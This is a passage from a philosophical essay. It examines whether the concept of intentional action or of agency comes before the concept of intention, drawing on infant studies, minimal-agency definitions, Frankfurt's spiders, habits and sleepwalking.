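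Levy presents his argument as the reverse of one of Davidson's. In a late paper, Davidson claimed that intentional action cannot emerge before belief and desire, because intentional actions are those that beliefs and desires cause and explain. Levy replies that intentional action emerges before intention, so it cannot be explained by intentions that cause it. But Levy's evidence is about when children can think about intentions, and they may have intentions long before that, just as they digest food for years before they have the concept of digestion. A defender of the standard theory can therefore accept everything Levy says about concepts and still hold that intentions cause intentional actions and make them intentional.

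Levy accepts that his opponents can retreat to this metaphysical claim, but doubts that many would want to. He cites Velleman, who wanted to explain what people ordinarily mean by "action" because their practices of deliberating, explaining behaviour and judging it morally are designed for action as they conceive it. An account of something quite different would not help philosophers understand those practices.

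### Whether the early concept survives

To answer Butterfill's objection, Levy needs evidence that infants' way of understanding action continues into adulthood. Some of it comes from studies of how adults describe moving shapes. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed adults an animated film of geometric shapes, which the adults described as chasing, fleeing and hiding, although they must have known that shapes do none of these things. Laura Wagner and Susan Carey later asked adults to describe animations that psychologists had used with infants, in which a large ball seems to chase a small one. The adults used intentional language for 75 per cent of the scenarios in which infants had attributed goals, but for only 13 per cent of those in which infants had not.

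Susan Johnson found a similar match using a small, furry, remote-controlled robot. When the robot beeped in response to what a person did, adults said things like it was "looking for something". When it beeped at random, they described it mechanically, and one said it had turned because of a program. Adults treated the robot as an agent in the same conditions as infants did, whether or not it had something like a face.

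In *Contingency Is Not Enough*, Beier and Carey (2013) repeated the test with new conditions. An experimenter and an unfamiliar object interacted for a minute, and then the object turned to one side. The infants saw an object with brown fur and a head-like front, and the adults saw a smooth green one. The experimenters recorded whether infants looked in the direction the object had turned, and whether adults used psychological terms when they later wrote about the object.

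| Before the object turned | Infants of 12–13 months looked the same way | Adults who used psychological terms |
|---|---|---|
| The experimenter talked to the object, and it beeped in reply | Yes | 11 of 19 |
| The experimenter smiled and clapped his hands at the object, and it beeped in reply | Yes | Not tested |
| The experimenter watched the object with a neutral face and clapped two sticks together, and it beeped in reply | No | 2 of 17 |
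| The object beeped, but the experimenter ignored it | No | 3 of 16 |
| The experimenter talked to the object, but it did not respond | Not tested | 6 of 20 |
| A second unfamiliar object flashed its lights, and the first beeped in reply | Not tested | 2 of 17 |

Infants and adults responded in the same way in the three conditions that both groups saw. This is some evidence that a mechanism for detecting agents persists from infancy, but Beier and Carey leave open the possibility that the adults worked out what the experimenter wanted them to say and joined in his pretence. Against this, Beier and Carey point out that fewer adults joined in when he talked to the silent object, although he was pretending then too.

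Even if the mechanism persists, the concept may have changed. Grey hair may make a woman of forty think "grandmother", as it did when she was three, but she now means something different by the word. Similarly, these experiments show that the same displays prompt infants and adults to treat something as an agent, but not that they think the same thing about it. Beier and Carey counted only explicitly mental descriptions, such as that the object was "looking", "talking" or "wanting" something, and did not count "turned its head". Heider and Simmel's subjects also described shapes as wanting and thinking. If Levy is right that infants at first understand action without attributing mental states, these adults were applying ideas that the infants lacked.

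Levy also points out that adults often explain actions without mentioning a mental state. People say that Bernhard the baker gets up at three to have the bread ready by seven, rather than because he *intends* to have it ready. Perner and Frank Esken, who gave this example, think that such explanations are the norm and that people mention mental states only in special cases. Levy needs only the weaker claim that these explanations are central to how adults understand one another.

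This evidence is more relevant because it concerns what adults mean. But a speaker may leave out what is obvious. Suppose we learn that Bernhard gets up at three because he cannot sleep, and bakes only because he is bored. The bread is still ready by seven, but we would no longer say that he gets up *to* have it ready. The explanation seems to depend on what Bernhard has in mind, even though it does not mention his mind. If infants' explanations do not depend on this, then adults use the same form of words to express a different idea.

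Levy's own account gives another reason to suspect a change. He thinks that infants represent intentional action roughly, as goal-directed behaviour by an agent. He admits that this misclassifies some cases, such as a sleepwalker who makes herself a cup of tea. She is an agent and her behaviour has a goal, but adults would not say that she makes the tea intentionally. To exclude her, the child has to add something to the early concept. One obvious candidate is that the person must intend to do what she is doing. If children add this, the mature concept of acting intentionally contains the concept of intention, which is the kind of rebuilding that Butterfill described. Levy could reply that children add something else, such as awareness of what one is doing, but none of his evidence shows which of these they add.

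Levy's remaining evidence comes from studies that followed the same children for years:

- Yamaguchi and colleagues (2009) retested four-year-olds who had watched goal-directed shapes as infants. Those whose attention had declined more during habituation, which the researchers took as a sign of faster processing, did better on a set of tasks about other people's minds.
- Gisa Aschersleben and colleagues (2008) found that six-month-olds' performance in a test like Woodward's was correlated with their understanding of false belief at four, but not with their performance on other tasks about the mind.
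- Beate Sodian and colleagues (2016) tested children at 7 months, 18 months and 5 years. Those who had identified the goals of actions at 7 months and anticipated the goals of interrupted actions at 18 months were more likely, at 5 years, to judge that someone who caused harm by accident had meant well.

Levy reports that all these studies controlled for factors such as intelligence and language ability. The results make it plausible that early understanding of goals helps children learn about minds later. However, a correlation between an early ability and a later one does not show that the child has kept the same concept. For example, children who are quick to recognise grandmothers at three might also be quick to understand family trees at eight. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that the two abilities may also be linked because some infants are more interested in people and so learn more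 about them.

### Which intentions the argument is about

Levy's argument concerns only prior intentions, and people can act intentionally without one, as when someone waves to a neighbour on impulse. A defender of the standard theory will therefore often explain intentional action by the intention *with which* someone acts. Levy's argument leaves open the possibility that infants who watch a successful reach already attribute such an intention to the person reaching, and so grasp intentional action and one kind of intention together.

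Levy answers that, on the standard view, intention-in-action is a derivative notion. Someone acting with an intention is in the same plan-like state as someone with a prior intention, but is already carrying out the plan. This is a fair reply to Bratman, who explains intention through planning. It is less effective against a philosopher who starts with the intentions people have while acting and treats planning as a later development, and who can therefore accept that children understand intentional action before they understand plans.

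Levy also has trouble applying the same standard to both concepts. He defines an intention as a commitment to a plan, but his evidence that infants grasp intentions by about ten months is that they can identify the goal of a failed reach, which does not require the idea of a plan. If he insists on plans, children probably acquire the concept of intention later than ten months, which helps the second premise. But he would then be requiring a full understanding of intention and only a rough understanding of intentional action. An equally demanding standard for intentional action would require infants to tell the sleepwalker from someone who makes tea on purpose, and no experiment shows that six-month-olds can do this.

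Suppose instead that a rough understanding is enough for both. Levy writes that understanding that *agents* have goals, and not just that actions do, would amount to understanding the basic idea of intending. He also says that infants in their first six months or so represent goal-directed behaviour by an agent. It is a small step from "an agent is doing something that has a goal" to "an agent has a goal". If infants can take that step at six months, they acquire both concepts at about the same time, and the second premise is false. They seem to have taken it by nine months, when they assign different preferences to different people, and this is slightly earlier than the age Levy gives for intention.

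Antilici's point that some tests cannot distinguish two concepts applies here too. Someone who successfully reaches for a ball on purpose normally also intends to get it, so an infant could pass the tests with successful reaches by attributing an intention. Levy relies on the tests with failed reaches to show that younger infants do not do this. But eight-month-olds may fail those tests because a failed reach gives them less evidence of its goal, in which case we can infer little from their failure about which concepts they have.

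### Whether neither concept comes first

Levy distinguishes two versions of the view that neither concept is prior. The first is that each concept depends on the other. Children would then have to acquire the two together, and Levy rejects this version because of evidence that they don't. The second is that neither concept is derived from the other. Levy finds this incredible, and cites Anscombe and Bratman, who both thought that intending and acting intentionally must have something in common.

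Two concepts can have something in common even if neither derives from the other. The concepts of aunt and uncle, for example, are both built from the ideas of a parent and a sibling, but a child could understand either without the other, and learning one first would not make it prior. Acting intentionally and intending might be related in this way. Both might be built from the ideas of an agent and a goal. Acting intentionally would add that the agent is doing something about the goal, and intending would add that the agent is committed to it. Anscombe and Bratman would then be right that the concepts have a common root, but Levy's conclusion would not follow.

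People's use of the words also suggests that the connection is not simple. Joshua Knobe found that when behaviour is morally good, people's judgements about whether someone acted intentionally closely follow their judgements about what she intended. But when it is bad, they tend to say that she brought about an effect intentionally even if she only foresaw it. The man who keeps pumping poisoned water into a cistern is an example.

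Levy replies that he is concerned with the concepts philosophers study, and that one concept can apply without another in this way even if the two are not independent. The second reply is reasonable, but the first is awkward for him because his evidence comes from infants and from adults who are not philosophers. If ordinary usage can differ from the philosophical concepts, he needs to explain why the way children learn their concepts is a good guide to the philosophical ones.

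### The agent in Levy's argument

Levy needs the idea of an agent because goal-directed behaviour is not always intentional action. A sunflower turns towards the sun in a goal-directed way, but not on purpose. An opponent could say that the sunflower lacks an intention, so infants who see only goals do not yet understand intentional action. Levy replies that the missing element could instead be an agent. Infants who represent goal-directed behaviour *by an agent* would then have a rough concept of intentional action without any concept of intention.

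If this is right, the concept of an agent comes before both concepts Levy discusses. On his account, infants recognise an intentional action by recognising that an agent is behaving in a goal-directed way, so they must be able to recognise agents. But an infant can recognise an agent without recognising an intentional action, for instance when she sees her mother asleep or someone being pushed. If the concept of intending depends on the concept of intentional action, as Levy concludes, it also depends indirectly on the concept of an agent. His argument would therefore support Steward's view that agency comes first better than it supports the claim in his paper's title.

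A defender of the standard conception could object that an agent just is something that can act intentionally, which would make the two concepts depend on each other. But Levy cannot understand "agent" this way, because he uses the concept of an agent to explain how infants come to recognise intentional action. He says infants identify agents by cues such as moving without being pushed and making other things move.

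Those cues may not be enough to distinguish agents from other things that pursue goals. A heat-seeking missile, another of Levy's examples of something that pursues a goal without being an agent, moves by itself and has a large effect on what it hits. An infant who relied only on self-motion, causal power and goal-directedness would count the missile as an agent. Levy can accept this as a mistake that a rough concept allows. But adults need a richer concept of an agent to avoid the mistake, and a defender of the standard conception will suggest that they get it by adding intentions.

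The ages are also a problem. Levy writes that psychologists agree that infants grasp agency by five or six months, but some of the experiments he cites for the combination of cues tested older infants. The infants who expected a hand behind a flying beanbag were ten and twelve months old, and it was only between ten and fourteen months that infants came to expect that things that move others can move themselves. There is earlier evidence of parts of the concept, such as six-month-olds reacting differently to a hand and a mechanical grasping device. But if infants do not put the parts together until about ten months, they acquire Levy's rough concept of intentional action at about the age when he thinks they acquire the concept of intention.

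### Sims's argument from reference

Andrew Sims argues that the early concept matters without assuming that its content stays the same. He compares it to words for natural substances. People used the word "gold" for thousands of years before anyone knew that gold is the element with 79 protons. They identified it by its colour and weight, and sometimes mistook other things for it, but they were still talking about gold. The word's reference depended on the metal they were dealing with, not on how they would have described it.

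Sims thinks that the concept of an agent refers to agents in the same direct way. His argument, published in 2019, has two premises:

1. People first relate to agents through a mental mechanism that works without conscious thought. To do its job, the mechanism needs a simple early concept, or "proto-concept", that refers directly to agents and does not pick them out by a description.
2. The adult concept of an agent inherits its reference from this proto-concept.

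He concludes that philosophers have to look to the sciences that study agents to discover what agents are, because they cannot find out by analysing the concept. In the same way, nobody could have discovered the structure of gold by thinking about the meaning of "gold". If he is right, the standard theory is wrong to define action in terms of its mental causes.

The mechanism sometimes makes mistakes, as when it responds to the shapes in Heider and Simmel's film. Sims allows for this by suggesting that the cases where it works correctly could fix what the concept refers to. He adds that even the response to the film is not a complete mistake, because an agent made the film.

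Sims's argument can survive Butterfill's objection because it needs only the concept's reference to continue, not its content. Adults may replace everything infants think about agents and still be thinking about the same things, as chemists did when they replaced earlier ideas about gold. This also makes Sims's conclusion different from Levy's. Levy tries to show how one concept depends on another, whereas Sims denies that the concept of an agent needs to be explained through any other concept.

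"Agent" may not work like "gold". Gold is a single substance, but infants respond to hands, faces, boxes that move by themselves and objects that beep as if in conversation. These cues may all be signs of one kind of thing, such as an animal. If they are signs of several, "agent" may be more like "jade", a name for what turned out to be two different minerals. It is also hard to tell which of the mechanism's responses are correct without already knowing which things are agents. Sims could appeal to what the mechanism evolved to detect, but that claim would need separate evidence.

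The second premise is also questionable, because people can narrow a concept as they learn. A philosopher who reserves "agent" for beings that act for reasons may have started with the same mechanism as everyone else, but she no longer uses the word for everything the mechanism detects. If most adults narrow the concept in a similar way, the adult concept does not have the same reference as the infant's.

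The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the standard theory is about what intentional agency consists in, not what "agent" means. A defender of the theory can therefore accept Sims's account of the concept. But, as Sims anticipates, this reply weakens the usual way of testing the theory, which is against intuitions about cases. The unnerved climber, for example, is a problem for the theory because people feel that he has not acted. If the theory is an empirical hypothesis, that feeling is weaker evidence, just as people's intuitions about gold did not settle what gold is made of. Defenders would then need other reasons for deciding which movements count as actions.

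### What children can tell us about concepts

Studies of children can more easily disprove than prove that one concept depends on another. If a child clearly understood that people are agents but had no concept of intention, then someone could understand agency, at least as that child does, without understanding intention. But it is difficult to show that she lacks the concept of intention and has not just failed a hard test.

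The order in which children learn two concepts does not by itself show that the later one depends on the earlier one. Most children learn to walk before they learn to read, but reading does not depend on walking. To find out whether understanding intention depends on understanding agency, psychologists could look for people who lack the concept of agency and test whether they can acquire the concept of intention. Leslie's evidence about autism gives a partial answer, because it suggests that children can understand agents and goals while having difficulty with attitudes such as belief. If the concept of agency comes first, there should be no children who understand what people intend but cannot recognise that anyone is acting.

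Even that would only be evidence about how people acquire the concept of intention. Butterfill's objection would still leave open how adults understand agency once they have both concepts. To answer that, philosophers have to examine the adult concepts and ask whether they can say what an agent is without mentioning intentions, or what an intention is without mentioning someone who acts.

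## Agency without intention in animals, habits and simple organisms

Steward tries to say what an agent is without mentioning intentions. She takes the infant studies as support, and also argues that adults keep the simple concept of an agent and use it whenever they watch animals.

### The cockerel and the paramecium

Wittgenstein remarked that we say the cock calls the hens by crowing, and that this looks quite different once we imagine the crowing setting the hens in motion by mere physical causation. Steward asks what we were supposing before the change. Few people think that the cock believes his crowing will bring the hens, or that the hens understand what he wants and agree to come. In her view, we suppose something simpler, which applies to any agent:

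1. It can move at least some parts of what we think of as its body. We say that the cockerel is puffing out his chest, as if the chest were his to move.
2. It has some form of subjectivity, which affects how it deals with its surroundings.
3. It has at least some rudimentary mental states, such as wanting, trying and perceiving.
4. It settles how certain parts of its body move. Nothing makes these movements inevitable beforehand, and we attribute them first to the agent and only then to whatever triggered them.

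If a cockerel hurries across the yard, we might say that he saw a dog, wanted shade or was trying to get nearer to the hens. These explanations mention mental states, but Steward doubts that the states are propositional attitudes, because "want" and "try" do not easily take a "that" clause. Instinct makes the cockerel look for food and shelter, but we assume that he decides exactly where to look as he goes along. Steward can therefore count him as an agent even if Davidson was right that creatures without language have no beliefs.

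On Steward's account, an agent need not have beliefs, but something that felt, wanted and perceived nothing would not be an agent. Her four conditions don't require commitment to a plan, but they do require trying, and trying to reach the hens sounds much like acting with the intention of reaching them. A philosopher who starts from intention-in-action could object that Steward has included intention under another name. Her best reply is that trying and intending are different, as O'Shaughnessy (2008) also holds in *The Will*. To test this reply, we need cases in which someone tries to do something, or simply does it, without intending anything.

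Steward's contrasting example is the paramecium, a single-celled pond organism. Under a microscope, it can look as if it is going somewhere. Steward thinks we should stop regarding it as an agent once we learn that a few simple equations govern its path. Simple chemical processes can then explain all its movements, which leaves nothing for a "paramecium-self" to control.

She acknowledges that this reasoning might extend to worms, then to cows and finally to people, since chemical processes move us too. She replies that action plays a growing part in behaviour as organisms become more complex, and that explaining a movement chemically does not rule out explaining it as an action.

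It is unclear whether the paramecium fails to qualify as an agent because the equations are simple or because they fix its movements. If the problem is that they fix its movements, complicated equations would exclude the cockerel too, and whether there are any agents would depend on whether the laws of nature leave some movements open. If the problem is simplicity, agency is probably a matter of degree. Steward's fourth condition suggests that the problem is fixed movements, while her remarks about complexity suggest that it is simplicity. She concedes that she has not shown that any animal, or even any human, meets the four conditions. However, her main claim is about what the concept of an agent contains, and people can have a concept that nothing satisfies.

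### Minimal agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), set a much lower standard, which requires no mental states. They start from the idea that an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in a particular environment. They derive three conditions from this:

- **Individuality.** The system marks itself off from its surroundings. A cell does this by constantly producing its own parts and membrane. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them.
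- **Interactional asymmetry.** The system is an active source of what goes on between it and its surroundings.
- **Normativity.** The interaction can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system itself. A planet cannot fail to follow the laws of nature, but a cell can fail to get what it needs to survive.

They apply the conditions to five cases:

| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Own norm? | Agent? |
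|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis that benefits it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second condition is hard to make precise. An agent need not supply most of the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and makes only slight adjustments. Statistical measures of influence have trouble too. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who slips off it fall in almost the same way, although only the diver is doing something. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore define the asymmetry in terms of *modulation*, which they express in three equations. In slightly simplified notation, they are:

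- dS/dt = F(S, E, Q)
- dE/dt = G(S, E, Q)
- Δp = H(S), for a limited time, where p is part of Q

Here S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. In the first two equations, agent and environment influence each other symmetrically. In the third, the agent's state changes some of the conditions, which breaks the symmetry. The diver's leg muscles take her from standing on rock to falling freely, and gravity then causes most of her motion.

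In the full definition, an agent is an *autonomous* system that adaptively regulates its interaction with its environment. An autonomous system is a network of processes in which each process depends on another, helps make another possible, and would run down if isolated. Regulation is adaptive if it helps keep some of these processes going.

A bacterium meets this definition by changing how often its flagella, the filaments that drive it, reverse their rotation. This tends to move it towards higher concentrations of food. It receives only a signal that grows stronger or weaker, and it does not represent the food as a goal or have any notion of its own movement through space. But it produces its own membrane, changes its own course, and will die if it fails to feed.

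So a bacterium passes Barandiaran and colleagues' test, while the larger and more complex paramecium fails Steward's. This is because the tests differ. A paramecium also maintains itself and swims towards food, so it should count as a minimal agent on the first test, and a bacterium would fail Steward's conditions for the same reasons as a paramecium. Steward thinks that if simple equations predict an organism's swimming, there is nothing left for the organism to settle. For Barandiaran and colleagues, such equations could describe how the organism regulates its interaction with its surroundings. Their test also doesn't require subjectivity.

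Biologists can check for minimal agency without deciding what a creature feels, but the concept may include too much. When a woman sweats on a hot day, her body regulates its exchange of heat with the air and so helps to keep her alive, yet sweating is not something she does. Barandiaran and colleagues could answer that the system as a whole must do the regulating, rather than a subsystem following a fixed norm, though they admit that this requirement is difficult to spell out. It may also exclude their own best example, the bacterium, which steers by means of a specialised subsystem, although its metabolism affects how that subsystem works.

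The link to survival is hard to apply to humans, since a mountaineer may risk her life for a view. The definition allows for this, because the self-sustaining network can consist of habits or social practices as well as chemical reactions. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) accordingly traces agency from self-maintaining protocells up to human autonomy. But the more kinds of network we allow, the harder it is to say which of them is the agent.

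### Frankfurt's spider

A spider is more plausible as an agent than a bacterium, and less likely than a person to have made plans. In 1978, Harry Frankfurt used spiders to argue that the difference between acting and being moved does not depend on intentions. When a spider walks across its web, it is active. If someone picks it up and moves its legs, it is passive. *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders*, a set of teaching slides, reconstructs the argument as follows:

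1. Spiders do some things, while other things merely happen to them.
2. People's actions differ in just the same way from what merely happens to people.
3. Spiders intend nothing and never deliberate.
4. So, from 1 and 3, intention cannot explain the contrast in spiders.
5. So, from 2 and 4, intention cannot explain the contrast in humans.

Some spiders make the third premise doubtful. *Don't Spiders Have Intentions?* gives the example of *Portia*, a jumping spider that stalks other spiders. It can take a long detour during which it loses sight of its prey, which looks like carrying out a plan. The slides also quote Buehler (2019), who thinks that spiders, like many other animals that flexibly control what they do, very likely lack "conceptual intentions". Even if *Portia* has intentions, Frankfurt could choose a less resourceful spider, because he needs only one kind of creature that acts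 without intending.

The better reply for a defender of the intention-first view is to reject the second premise. She can say that people act in virtue of their intentions, while spiders do something that only resembles acting. This is consistent, but it implies that a person is passive in one sense when someone else lifts her arm, and a spider is passive in a different sense when someone else lifts its leg. It is simpler to suppose that both are passive in the same sense. This is a good reason to accept Frankfurt's premise, though it does not prove it.

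The argument also leaves open whether the spider acts intentionally. *Questions about intentional action* (2009) points out that Frankfurt uses "intentional movement" for any movement the agent guides, which includes the spider's, and distinguishes it from acting deliberately and self-consciously, which spiders don't do. So the spider may be an agent without plans and still do things on purpose, in a thin sense. This fits Steward's view, and would fit equally well with Levy's view that intentional action comes before intention.

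Frankfurt explained the active side of the contrast in terms of *guidance*. He called behaviour purposive if it adjusts to compensate for interference. Purposive behaviour is not always action. For example, a person's pupils widen when the light fades, but this is guided by a mechanism in her, not by her. By contrast, a driver who lets his car coast downhill because he is content with its speed is guiding it even if he never touches the brake, because he is ready to intervene.

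This account explains action by guidance rather than intention, but it still needs agents. To apply it, we have to know whether the whole creature or only a mechanism inside it is doing the guiding. Steward faces the same problem with the paramecium's "self", and Barandiaran and colleagues face it with subsystems. If nobody can solve this problem without using the idea of an agent, that idea is more basic than guidance.

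### Sunflowers, missiles and goals

We could avoid the problem by dropping the requirement that guidance come from the agent, and counting as an agent anything that adjusts its behaviour towards an outcome. A sunflower tracking the sun would then be an agent, and so would a missile that changes course to follow a hot engine. Goal-direction would be enough for agency, even without intentions or a mind.

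The concept of an agent is supposed to distinguish what a creature does from what goes on in it, and goal-direction alone does not do this. Suppose a bright lamp comes on, and a woman's pupils narrow as she turns her head away. Both changes reduce the light entering her eyes, and both would adjust if the lamp moved closer, but only turning her head is something she does.

The other accounts differ over the sunflower and the missile. Steward would exclude both, since neither has a point of view. The 2009 definition excludes the missile because its makers chose its target and hitting that target does nothing to sustain the missile. But the sunflower builds and repairs itself and gains light by turning, so it probably qualifies, unless a subsystem rather than the whole plant does the turning.

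Recent definitions differ as much as earlier ones. One proposal defines agency as "autonomous directedness", which requires neither a mind nor a purpose, and which plants, mobs, ecosystems and artefacts can all have to some degree. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) holds that the essential property is an agent's ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of its actions, or roughly, to work out what would happen if it did something else. A sunflower presumably cannot do this. The definition does not mention intentions, but it does mention the agent's *actions*, so it seems circular. Barandiaran and colleagues warn against defining agency through action for this reason.

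It is much easier to say what a spider lacks compared with a person than to say what it has. Pacherie's *Agency* therefore turns from human action to simpler forms of behaviour, and asks what minimal conditions they must meet to count as genuine agency. The recent definitions suggest that one can at least try to state these conditions without using the concept of intention. These definitions conflict, and a critic may blame that on giving up the concept. But requiring intention gives a clearer boundary only by excluding the spider, which seems worse than leaving the boundary vague.

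### Idle movements

The intention-first view is more plausible for people, who clearly have intentions. Showing that people sometimes act without them requires examples of actions that no intention explains. One candidate is tapping a foot while absorbed in something else. Philosophers call such movements *sub-intentional* actions, meaning they are not intentional under any description. If there are any, the standard conception of action is false, since it says that every action is intentional under some description.

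O'Shaughnessy asks how a stray impulse to tap the left foot reaches the left foot when the person is thinking about something else. He answers that people have an immediate feeling of where their limbs are, which does not depend on concepts. He concludes that moving one's body is more primitive than thinking and closer to hunger or thirst. But he also writes that willing, a desire to act and an intention are each essential to a bodily action. This seems to leave no room for sub-intentional actions, and in the 2008 edition he calls his own examples "putative". His account of how the foot moves therefore supports opponents of the standard conception better than his considered view of intention does.

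Steward used idle movements to argue that philosophers *over-mentalise* agency by requiring more mental states than acting involves. A woman who jiggles her foot during a lecture may have no belief or desire that makes jiggling it seem worthwhile, but the movement differs from a spasm because she can stop as soon as she notices it.

A defender might reply that the woman is not acting at all. This is more plausible than it sounds, because being able to stop a movement does not make it an action. People can hold their breath, but they do not usually count each breath as something they do. However, someone tapping her foot may also keep time with music and adjust when the tune changes, which looks more like acting than breathing does.

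Another reply is that a very specific intention controls the foot. The brain controls movement through *motor representations*, which specify how the body is to move. In *Motor Intentions*, Brozzo attributes to Pacherie the view that whenever such a representation guides an action, the person has an equally detailed intention, called an M-intention. Brozzo argues that only some M-intentions satisfy the constraints that intentions should meet.

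M-intentions can be used to defend the standard conception, but only by making "intention" mean something much weaker. In Bratman's sense, an intention resists reconsideration and has to fit the person's other plans. Whatever controls the woman's foot-tapping meets neither condition, since she stops as soon as a neighbour glares and has no plans that the tapping could conflict with. If it still counts as an intention, the spider may have intentions too, and we no longer learn much about what agents are from the claim that they need intentions.

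In *Are there subintentional actions?*, Hornett (2024) defends the standard conception without relying on M-intentions. He argues that the main argument for sub-intentional actions has a structural fault, and that two natural ways to repair it fail. He also argues that one of the main reasons for regarding these movements as actions is a reason against calling them sub-intentional. Evidence of control could be such a reason, since the more readily someone adjusts her tapping to the music, the stronger the case both that she is acting and that she is keeping time on purpose. Foot-tapping is therefore weak evidence that agency can exist without intention, because the clearest cases of action are also the ones in which an intention is most plausible.

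### Habits

Habitual behaviour is complex enough that few people would deny it is action. In *Illusions of Intentionality*, Carruthers (2025) describes a man who makes coffee every morning. Entering the kitchen triggers a familiar sequence of taking down the pot and grinder and fetching the beans. Asked why he did this, he says that he wanted coffee and knew he had to grind the beans first. Carruthers thinks this explanation is false because the man had no goal of making coffee, even unconsciously. He thinks people explain behaviour through beliefs and desires so automatically that they do not notice how often they are wrong, even about themselves.

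The defender can appeal to a wider plan. Bratman counts general policies as intentions, and this man may have a policy of making coffee in the morning, which the habit carries out. He would presumably stop if he remembered that he had given up coffee. Ordinary judgements also favour some such link. In *Folk psychology and proximal intentions*, Mele, Nadelhoffer and Khoudary (2021) found that non-philosophers' judgements fit well with the view that someone who does a thing intentionally must have some relevant intention, though not necessarily an intention to do exactly that thing. So Carruthers may be wrong that the man made the coffee without any intention, even if he is right that the man had no goal in mind as he reached for the grinder.

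The defender cannot appeal to the wider plan in another of Carruthers's examples. Someone goes into a bathroom on a gloomy afternoon to fetch nail scissors, switches on the light, and finds herself brushing her teeth. Switching on the light has triggered her bedtime routine. She may have a policy of brushing her teeth before bed, but it is not bedtime, and she intends to fetch the scissors. The defender also cannot easily deny that she is acting, since she has picked up the brush and is moving it around her mouth with some skill.

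Anscombe's approach has difficulty with this case as well. For Anscombe, an action is not intentional if the agent answers "Why are you doing that?" by saying that she was not aware of doing it, which is what the woman would say. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) argues that Anscombe's approach can account for passive, automatic and habitual actions better than existing theories based on Frankfurt's idea of guidance. To account for this case, the approach would need some other description under which the woman acts intentionally, and "brushing my teeth" does not seem to be one.

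The defender could still appeal to a motor intention, or *motor schema*, that controls the brushing. But in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of this reply, motor schemata usually serve a person's goals and intentions. In the bathroom, the schema serves no goal the woman has at the time. This makes the slip a much better example of action without intention than foot-tapping, because it is clearly an action and goes against her plan.

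A habit can also persist when it no longer gives people what they want. In an experiment that David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues published in 2011, people who habitually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much when it was a week old as when it was fresh, although they disliked the stale popcorn. This is less decisive than the slip in the bathroom, since they may have intended to eat popcorn during the film and not attended to the taste. But it suggests that what people want from an action sometimes has little effect on whether they keep doing it.

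People often act on the spur of the moment, without conscious reflection, and nobody doubts that they are active then. Some philosophers nevertheless say that people are passive when they act from habit. Carruthers (2025), in *Which actions?*, grants that actions taken after reflection involve more of a person's beliefs and values, so it makes sense to hold her especially responsible for them, but he thinks skilled and emotional actions involve the self just as much. The woman in the bathroom is a harder case, because brushing her teeth at that moment expresses very little about what she wants. Still, that seems a reason to excuse her rather than to deny that she did it.

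### Skill and panic

A tennis serve at 125 miles an hour reaches a receiver standing 12 feet behind the baseline in about half a second. According to Carruthers, it takes almost that long for what the eye registers to reach consciousness. The receiver therefore has to choose forehand or backhand and start to swing before he consciously sees where the ball is going. A faster visual system guides his movement. If he later says that he saw the spin and decided to hit across the court, Carruthers thinks the receiver is mistaken.

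The tennis player may well be mistaken that he decided to hit a cross-court backhand, but this does not show that he returned the serve without intending to. He walked onto the court to play and crouched to receive. His stroke is part of that plan, and it is intentional under the description "returning the serve". Driving while talking, or improvising with a jazz band, can fit into a wider plan in the same way, without a separate intention for each detailed movement. So skilled action shows that processes other than intention control much of the detail, but it gives little reason to think that people can act skilfully without intending anything.

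Some philosophers use skill to support a more radical claim. They hold that explaining skill through mental representations requires implausibly many very specific representations, and that dispositions and direct responses to the situation explain it better. But people also decide in March to play in a tournament in June, and it is hard to see how to explain this without saying that they represent the tournament in advance. The argument is therefore more convincing as an account of how players hit the ball than of why they entered the tournament.

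Someone who panics has no such plan. When a bear emerges from a bush, a hiker may turn and run before she has decided anything. Carruthers says that an automatic urge moves her, and that she is wrong if she later explains that she wanted to get to safety. This is plausible for the first stride, which may be closer to a flinch than to an action. It is much less plausible that she has no goal if she runs for a minute, dodging trees and making for her car. The first stride is therefore the part of her flight that most clearly lacks an intention, but it is also the part that is least clearly an action.

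### The sleepwalker

Levy's sleepwalker makes tea, but not intentionally. Her behavior is as complex as a habit, but there is real doubt about whether anyone is controlling it. Someone who thinks agency requires intention could reply that she intends to make tea without being aware of it. But she did not decide to make tea before she fell asleep, and nothing suggests that she would fit it into any other plan. The only intention she could still have is a motor intention, of the sort that might also control the idle movement of a foot.

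The better reply is that the sleepwalker is not acting. Steward's conditions make this a serious possibility, because it is unclear whether she has a point of view and settles how her body moves, or whether a routine runs automatically. Frankfurt's test leaves the same uncertainty. Something clearly guides the kettle, but it could be the woman or only a mechanism in her.

Bianchi's *On Action and Integration* discusses a theory of John Hyman's that may suit the case better. For Hyman, an action is the causing of a change by a substance, and a human action results from the integrated operation of the person's cognitive and motor systems. The theory mentions neither intention nor the will. On this theory, whether the sleepwalker acts depends on how far the two systems are working together. They are doing so to some extent if she moves a chair out of her way and notices that the kettle is empty,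 but much less if she pours water where the cup usually stands and misses. This may vary between sleepwalkers and between moments of one night, so she might be an agent when she moves the chair but not when she pours the water.

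## Whether an account of intention must start from an agent

It seems possible to act without intending anything, as spiders do and as people do in slips of habit. An intention without an agent is harder to imagine, since an intention seems to need someone who could carry it out. A defender of the agency-first view may conclude that we must understand what an agent is before we can understand what an intention is. She could argue for this from the fact that every intention is someone's, from what people intend, or from the part people play in their own actions.

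### The bearer argument

The simplest argument is about who has intentions:

1. Every intention belongs to someone.
2. Whoever has an intention is an agent.
3. So nobody can understand what an intention is without understanding what an agent is.

Both premises are plausible, but the conclusion does not follow. Pains and beliefs belong to someone too, and a child can understand what a pain is without thinking of the person in pain as someone who acts. Every dent is in some object, but understanding dents requires only the idea of a surface, not of a car door. Similarly, thinking of an intention as someone's may require only the idea of a subject, meaning something that has states of mind.

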